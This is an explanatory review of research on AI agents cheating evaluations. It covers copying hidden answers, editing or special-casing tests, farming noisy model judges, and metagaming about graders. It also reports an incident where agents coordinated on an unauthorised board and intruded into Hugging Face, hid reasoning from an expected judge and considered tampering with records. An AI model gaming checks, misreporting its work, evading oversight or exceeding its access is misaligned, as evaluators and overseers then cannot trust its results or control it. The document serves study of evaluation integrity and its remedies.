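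The main experiment used 34 tasks from Kaggle competitions, including predicting house prices, grading essays and finding tumour-like growths in medical images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Chen, Lau and colleagues found exploitation in 403 of the 1,326 runs, or about 30%. Exploitation occurred on every task, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never did it.

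The GPT models exploited the answers in 61.0% of their runs, mostly by copying them straight into the submission. The Claude models exploited them in 27.3% of runs and more often trained on the answers, which is less blatant but still makes the public score unreliable. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 97.1% of runs.

These counts rely on GPT-5.4's judgment of which rounds were exploitative. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92.1% of a sample. Its errors were 15 missed cases and two false alarms, so the true counts may well be higher.

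Agents with better private scores tended to exploit more. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But the 13 agents came from only four model families, and the Llama models rarely exploited anything, so differences between developers' training methods may explain part of the pattern.

The size of the gap between public and private scores is a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers on a task that required writing out Russian text as it would be spoken. It scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private, a gap that could easily pass for mild overfitting. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers on a task that required locating characters in old Japanese manuscripts, and scored 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private. Ordinary methods already worked well on the Russian task.

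### What the user says

Chen, Lau and colleagues also varied the user's messages. They did this with four agents on three of the tasks, so each percentage below comes from only 12 runs.

| Tone of the user's messages | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25.0% | 19.67 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 |
| Insistent (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 |
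| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 |

Agents exploited the visible tests earlier when users pressured them, though abuse had less effect than insistence. The runs with abusive users also had the worst results on the hidden tests.

The wording of the rules had a larger effect. With the default prompt, agents exploited the public answers in all 12 runs. They still did so in nine runs when the prompt described the answers as part of a held-out test, to be used for evaluation and not for training or tuning. When the prompt explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, agents exploited them in only one run.

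The held-out wording left a loophole. On the Japanese manuscripts, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the prompt, decided that it should not train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. With the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the Russian answers but dropped the idea after rereading the instruction. Its public and private scores were both 0.97.

This is encouraging when the forbidden uses can be listed in advance. But in Anthropic's experiment, the researchers had not predicted the agents' methods, so they could not have banned each one by name.

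### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written description. A program that follows the description must fail, so the pass rate is the cheating rate, and nobody has to judge the code.

Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer. For instance, one task asks for a count of certain numbers between 10 and 20, and the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The "conflicting" version kept the correct test and added a second one that expects a different answer for the same input. Simple special-casing can pass the one-off version but not the conflicting one, because the function would have to return two different values for one input.

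Models got around this in several ways. Some edited the tests, despite instructions not to. Others wrote functions that counted their own calls and changed their answers accordingly, or that returned an object Python treats as equal to anything. On the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, the Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

When GPT-5 had access to the tests, it cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Zhong and colleagues measured these rates using prompts they had already refined to discourage cheating. The agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback after each failure. Across all models, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks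 from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues then changed the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Part of the drop in cheating follows from the design, because an agent that can't see a test whose expected answer is 3 has no reason to return 3, even if it would have done so after seeing the test. The result shows that hiding tests removes this opportunity to cheat, but not that it makes an agent more honest.

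Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them while keeping the benefit of visible tests for honest work. This worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing, but agents could still special-case the tests or use an object that compares equal to anything.

Two other changes left the tests fully visible. One was a stricter prompt that told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, rather than shape the code around the test. The other, tried in a separate experiment, let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help.

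| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The same kind of instruction that almost eliminated cheating on short puzzles made only a modest difference on large software projects. The option to ask for help worked much better there for the OpenAI models, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option may help because it gives an acceptable way to stop to an agent that would otherwise have to keep submitting and be repeatedly pressured to pass.

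### Hidden tests that ask for too much

An impossible test can also get into a benchmark by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had already checked for fairness. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

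They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems. OpenAI sorted the faults into groups:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution did not need. One report asked a program that draws diagrams of code to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct solution with any other function name crashed before the tests could run.
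- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single missing answer in a mathematical function called `nthroot_mod`. The human programmer had fixed two further issues at the same time, and the hidden tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500-problem benchmark, so an agent that worked honestly from the descriptions alone would struggle to score much above 84%.

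Hidden tests that rely on details missing from the task produce another kind of misleading gap. An agent can write a correct program, pass every test it can think of and still fail the hidden ones. In the earlier example, this would happen if a hidden test called the function `check_prime` when the task never mentioned that name.

They also reward an agent for knowing things it shouldn't know. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a popular tool for building websites, though the description did not explicitly ask for it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from public release notes during training, and it expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. OpenAI also showed that GPT-5.2,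 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some of its hidden tests are too strict, while others are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory. A hidden test result therefore doesn't prove whether a program works.

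### A perfect score from saved answers

Agents can sometimes find the hidden answers in files they have access to. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents that found saved results from earlier evaluations scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. The same set-up scored 68.1% (32 of 47) in a sandbox with those files removed and no tools. On six sets of cases, agents with access to the saved answers always scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Removing the tools may also have lowered the clean scores slightly, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the leaked answers.

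One of the 47 test cases had a mistake in its expected answer, which classed a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach of contract. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, but the agents gave it because it was in the file. Their pass was a warning sign, as was GPT-5.2's success on the nearly impossible SWE-bench problems, because in both cases the agent must have had information from outside the task.

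### How often do current agents cheat?

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are well behind the models of late 2026. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes newer models, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, adds figures for several models, including the two with the highest rates.

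| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in this table mean little. The difference between 4% and 50%, however, is too large to be noise.

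Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than exploiting tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate is a good sign about a model's general conduct, but a researcher can't infer from it how often the model would special-case a visible test or exploit a hidden grader over hundreds of attempts.

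The same model can cheat at very different rates in different settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. GPT-5.4, which exploited the public answers in 97.1% of runs under an insistent user, cheated in 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The kind of task also matters. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 17 models cheated without any prompting in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

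What an agent sees other agents do also influences whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

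The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents were given a new task and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This matters for set-ups like Anthropic's, where research agents share findings and code. If one agent finds a way to exploit the visible tests, marking its entry as disqualified may not be enough. Removing the entry before other agents read it would be safer.

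## How do agents guess what an unseen grader rewards?

Agents base their guesses on what graders rewarded in training, published descriptions of benchmarks, the wording of the task, and earlier feedback. Some guesses are accurate enough to defeat a test. Others are wrong, and one contributed to a serious security incident in July 2026.

### Where the guesses come from

Developers train advanced models on many tasks with automatic graders. A model that has solved thousands of programming tasks graded by tests has good reason to expect hidden tests on the next one, even if nobody mentions them. In an example from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted, and whether they would catch its workaround.

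Training can also teach a model that unintended methods are rewarded. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although its interface had no way to set one. The agent worked around the interface and received the reward.

Agents can also learn about a grader from benchmark papers. Researchers publish their scoring methods so that others can repeat the work, and an agent with web access can read them. A model may also have seen the paper in its training data.

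The prompt can contain clues that its author did not intend as instructions. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Finally, scores can reveal a grader's rules as well as its answers. If adding a summary raises a model judge's score on two reports in a row, the agent may conclude that the judge rewards summaries. Some agents look for such information deliberately. Højmark and colleagues recount METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

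Agents also guess what would make a person suspicious. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct labels without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### OpenAI's metagaming study

The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. OpenAI uses it only for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task itself does not fully explain. The reasoning counts even if it is wrong or the model never decides whether it is in a test. For example, a model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not a monitor exists.

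OpenAI compared early and late versions of its o3 model from a period of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, and then compared the late version with the released model. Another model read the written reasoning and flagged metagaming.

During capabilities training, metagaming increased in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tests. OpenAI also counted a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tests.

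Later training, including safety training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Situation | Metagaming in the late version | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz on which a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| A log with readings above a required limit, which the model has a motive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

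Misaligned actions also rose on the quiz, from 1.7% to 10.8%, but on the log task they fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether that fall was a real improvement or whether the model had only learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader.

During capabilities training, metagaming became steadily more common on the log task while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so more reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives did matter on the quiz, where reasoning about being evaluated increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

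Metagaming isn't misbehaviour in itself, and in several tests it became more common without a matching change in misaligned actions. It also seems rare in ordinary use. In samples of its traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. o3 is an old model by late 2026, but OpenAI saw the same increase in more recent training runs.

These rates measure how often models write about graders. They don't show whether the models guessed correctly or would have acted differently if they had guessed something else.

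### Training opposite beliefs into copies of a model

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment on whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

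The obvious experiment is to state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. But the model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did so when it saw a conflict between a grader's preference and the users', and it wrote its code the way the users wanted. The researchers therefore used training to change what the model believed:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
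2. A language model expanded each side's description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents covered what each side preferred, but never showed an AI acting on it.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents.
4. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

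The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and then change its behaviour to please them. The researchers saw this kind of inference in their early trials.

Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy shows behaviour $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

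$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the other authority.

The researchers first used small coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of o3 from the capabilities training, with 36 trained copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little.

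The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded that the task be finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
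|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the early version, the belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. In the late version, it multiplied them by almost 70. Each percentage behind these odds comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. The late version also had a much larger gap in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

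To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks, but on the three other tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. On one style choice, a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

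These results call for caution because training on the documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended belief. The researchers also needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents had failed. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked the example transcripts, so the rates are much better evidence. Because the experiment measured only behaviour, it does not identify what inside the model produces the effect.

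Another objection is that some of the fictional preferences are strange. A model might reasonably ignore a preference about quotation marks, because a company's leadership is unlikely to care much about them. But a demand for honesty is plausible, and the late version still broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. The strangeness of the preferences also can't easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect later in training.

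The 87% comes from a single training run without safety training, so it is not an estimate for any released product. Because the researchers supplied the model's belief about its grader, the experiment shows what a model does once it has such a belief, but not how often it would form a correct one on its own.

### How Claude recognised BrowseComp

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions it was given were extremely specific and combined many conditions, unlike an ordinary user's query, and it suspected an evaluation. It correctly named BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, as the likely one, and got around the test.

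The model needed the research and reasoning skills that BrowseComp was supposed to measure to do this. As models improve at such tasks, they may also get better at identifying the test. Leaving a benchmark's name out of the prompt does little to hide it if its questions have a recognisable style.

*The Evaluation Differential* also cites evidence from a model's internal activity, which showed signs that the model recognised an evaluation on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. An agent that can name a public benchmark can often look up its rules, though recognising a test doesn't by itself reveal them.

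### A wrong guess about ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. A successful attack produces a flag, a secret string that proves the agent got into the target. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes two checks. The first confirms the flag, and in the second a model judge reads the record of the agent's work to see whether the agent used the intended vulnerability.

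In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Its version had only the first check, which tested whether the submitted flag was correct. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the agents soon worked out how to compute the correct flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these for full marks, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a judge to disqualify them.

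The agents inferred this check, and both the paper and OpenAI's instructions gave them reason to expect it. The instructions told them to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another approach.

Agents that had seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the judge would find it in their records, and some warned newcomers not to look at the flag. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with those records.

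The agents also seemed to assume that the judge would not read their private reasoning, though a judge with the full record could have read it. METR is unsure why, but suggests they may have learned this during training, because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning.

About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In their investigations, OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already compute the flags. However, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and found the model's analysis often unreliable.

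The incident happened partly because the agents guessed wrong and partly because many of them had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

That ratio probably overstates the effect of impossibility. An agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to find a message board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join one the longer it let them reason. Some unsolved tasks may also be possible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible by the intended route. If they are right, models had produced correct flags for some of these tasks, and a scorer that checked only the flag would have counted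 them as successes.

### Should agents know the grading rules?

The argument for keeping grading rules secret is that agents can exploit rules they know. If an agent knows that a judge rewards reports with many citations, it can add citations without improving the research. The late version of o3 suggests that this danger is real. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so telling such a model about a flaw in the grader would be a bad idea.

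An agent that isn't told the grading rules will still guess them. Secrecy has no benefit if the guess is right, and a wrong guess can lead the agent to work on a problem that doesn't exist. Secrecy can also be unfair to honest agents. For example, some SWE-bench tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected correct programs that used a different name.

More disclosure would not have been enough to fix ExploitGym. If OpenAI had told the agents that it checked only the flag, they would have had little reason to study the scorer, but many would probably have submitted computed flags, and the results would have been worthless. If OpenAI had run the second check and said so, agents with impossible tasks would still have had a motive to fool it. OpenAI instead warned agents about a rule it did not enforce, which was worse than either option because the scores had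 no protection and the agents still had a reason to disguise their work.

A later benchmark, *CyberBinGym* (2026), avoids this mismatch. The paper states that the evaluation examines how an agent obtained the flag, so an agent that reads it will correctly expect this check. The benchmark also gives each copy of a task a new secret flag.

The best policy seems to be to publish what counts as a valid solution and which methods will disqualify it, while hiding the test items, the answers and how cheating is detected. Kaggle similarly publishes its metric and withholds the private answers. For a model judge, explaining the purpose of the work is safer than revealing the exact scoring instructions, because those instructions describe good work imperfectly. The evaluator's disclosures have to be true, because agents that discover a false one will have less reason to believe the next warning.

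### Clear aims, solvable tasks and permission to stop

Telling agents the true aim helps in some settings. In *Chasing the Public Score*, explicitly banning agents from using the public answers nearly eliminated that exploit. The stricter prompt in *ImpossibleBench* worked much better on short puzzles than on large software projects. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The prompt and software changed together, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the prompt contributed.

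A clear statement of the aim can correct a misunderstanding, but it may not change the behaviour of an agent that understands the aim and expects a reward for something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that this was outside their task, but METR found that they joined in anyway because they thought it would help their peers cheat. In the promise experiment, the late version of o3 had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but it usually followed the grader instead.

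Removing impossible tasks addresses the motive more directly. If the link between unsolved tasks and the message board is causal, leaving out those 198 tasks would have prevented most of the discussion there, but nobody has published a rerun without them. Dropping every task that no model has solved would also remove the hardest legitimate ones, which are especially useful for measuring new models, so someone has to check which unsolved tasks are possible. In open-ended research, it may be impossible to know this in advance.

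An agent therefore also needs an acceptable way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench*, the option to ask for human help greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI models. One ExploitGym agent concluded that its task was impossible, then posted the first request for help on the main message board. An official way to report an impossible task might have given it a better option, but only if the report could earn credit.

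It is hard to decide how much credit to give for reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose a solution earns one point, a correct report of impossibility earns half a point, and everything else earns nothing. An agent that is 90% sure its task is impossible can expect 0.45 points from reporting this and at most 0.1 from honest work, so reporting is better. But if it thinks a cheat has a 60% chance of success, it can expect 0.6 points from cheating, so cheating beats both.

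Giving a full point for a correct report would raise the expected value of reporting to 0.9, which is more than the expected value of cheating. It would also encourage agents to give up early on tasks that might be solvable. An agent only 60% sure that its task was impossible could expect 0.6 points from reporting and at most 0.4 from continuing. The evaluator also has to know which reports are correct. A benchmark can include some tasks that its designers have proved impossible, but when an agent reports that a research idea cannot work, a person may have to examine the agent's reasons.

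## What happens when the hidden score is noisy or comes from a model judge?

An agent can climb the leaderboard by resubmitting the same work if the grader's score varies each time and only the best score counts. Research agents have discovered this on their own, both with a noisy benchmark and with a model judge. Replacing the model judge with people removes this loophole but is very expensive, and experienced researchers often disagree about which research is good.

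### Why resubmitting identical work pays

A fixed answer key always gives the same list of predictions the same score. Scores for identical work vary when the grader retrains a model with a new random seed, has it write fresh answers, or asks a model judge whose verdict changes from one reading to the next. (Some evaluators also add noise deliberately, to protect the test data.)

Suppose repeated scores for one piece of work follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten scores is on average about 1.54 points above the true mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.51 points above it. The returns shrink because after k scores, the chance that the next one is a new best is only 1/(k + 1). But a resubmission takes seconds and can't lower the best score, whereas a new idea may take hours and fail.

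The damage goes beyond an inflated number. Suppose method A has a true mean of 70 and its agent submits it ten times, while method B has a true mean of 71 and its agent submits it once. The ranking then depends on what the grader does with repeats:

| Grader's policy | Average recorded score for A | How often A ranks above B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 71.5 | 68% |
| Return the stored first score for identical work | 70.0 | 24% |
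| Average all of a method's scores | 70.0 | 17% |
| Rescore both methods ten times afresh and average | 70.0 | 1% |

If the grader keeps the best score, the worse method wins about two times in three. Storing each submission's score and reusing it for exact copies removes the reward for resubmitting the same work, and it requires no extra grading. But the agent can still get a new score by changing a comma or a random seed, and a lucky first score is never corrected.

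Agents can also exploit averaging, though to a smaller degree. An agent that knows roughly what score its work deserves can stop after a lucky score and resubmit only after an unlucky one. With at most two submissions, this raises its average recorded score by about 0.2 points. Fixing the number of repeats in advance prevents this, but scoring each of 150 submissions ten times takes 1,500 gradings.

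Rescoring only the finalists takes far fewer gradings. Scoring 150 submissions once and the top five another ten times takes 200. The evaluator has to discard the finalists' earlier scores, because those scores were used to select them. Even then, if all five are equally good, the highest of the new averages will be about 0.4 points too high by luck.

These remedies work only on random noise. If a judge consistently gives higher scores to a confident tone, the average of a thousand of its scores will still contain that bias.

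### Three automated research runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published three case studies of its own automated research. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric used to score them. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored each finding on a held-out metric and posted it to a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's submissions. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

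The team found it hard to tell from the records how a run had gone, so it added check-ins, in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. A model judge then rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's goal and behavior matched the researcher's intent. An agent could lie in a check-in, and the question about competition makes it easy for the agent to blame the leaderboard, but the team could compare the answers with the agent's submissions.

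**Teaching a model new concepts.** The agents had to teach a model bundles of associated features, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing features when given some of them. The metric was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The best score rose in steady steps, and the human researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

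The check-ins revealed three exceptions. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had decided the held-out metric was mostly noise and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It explained that its final result would be its highest score, and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier.

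Storing scores for identical work would not have stopped that agent, because its settings differed slightly each time. A rising best score also does not show that nothing was wrong. If 200 equally good submissions received randomly varying scores, the best score would still rise about five times after the first submission. Arcadia's team judged that the cheating had not spoiled the run as a whole, but argued that subtle cases like this are the most important to catch.

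**Making a backdoor last.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger. The agents had to install one that would survive further training without harming the model's general abilities. The grader ran a fixed fine-tuning attack on each submitted model, then checked whether the backdoor was still there.

The metric reached its ceiling immediately, which the researchers had not intended. The agents independently built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. In a rerun with one fewer agent, they again concluded that the metric was saturated, built stronger attacks, and tried equivalent strategies.

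Arcadia's team calls this by far its most successful run and suggests that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. That's plausible, but the three runs had different tasks, so this run may have gone better because its task suited the agents, not because the metric was saturated. A direct test would give agents the same task with a metric that still had room to improve. The agents' reports also became harder to read as the run went on, with titles such as "completes the keying x meta 2x2", so the team had to work to verify the result.

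**Writing for a model judge.** The most open-ended task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers pick up Claude's opinions about safety by talking to it. Model judges scored the post on several criteria.

After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had quickly studied the judges and found them noisy, with the same text scoring 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another. All of them ended up resubmitting the same post in the hope of a higher score. The researchers tried to stop this in several ways:

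- They told the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights of the scoring criteria. The agents worked out that half the score now came from a model that debated the post, ran practice debates on models of their own, and concluded that this score was noisy too.
- They supplied a draft that a human researcher had written independently, as a new starting point. The agents submitted it, saw that it did not score highly, and dropped it.

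The original prompt told the agents to maximise the score, and they gave it priority over the later requests.

This run used Claude Fable 5 and lasted six hours. The team repeated it with Claude Opus 4.8 for 16 hours, with a different number of agents and no interventions, and the agents again resubmitted identical text. One of them called this "a near-zero-downside probe", which is accurate when only the best score counts. Both groups of agents also settled on the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a widely used evaluation program.

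The researcher had dismissed the whole rerun, but the check-ins showed some real work. One agent that had restarted with an empty memory began collecting and analysing posts from a research forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

Arcadia's team cautions that this task may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable, because it fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for arguments on only one side. The rerun kept the same assignment, so it can't show whether the assignment had this effect. The noise farming in the concept-teaching run happened without such a prompt, though on a much smaller scale.

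### Can models judge research proposals?

Resubmission would matter less if the judge's average verdict were a good guide to quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Because there was no answer key, it used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

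Baig and colleagues report that researchers' first preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

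The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points on 92 pairs, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance, and the test is too small to rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests at the time.

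Baig and colleagues found two faults that matter for any model judge. When the order of two proposals was swapped, a model's stated probability that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, the model chose correctly on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. An agent could exploit the bias toward direct answers by echoing the wording of its assignment.

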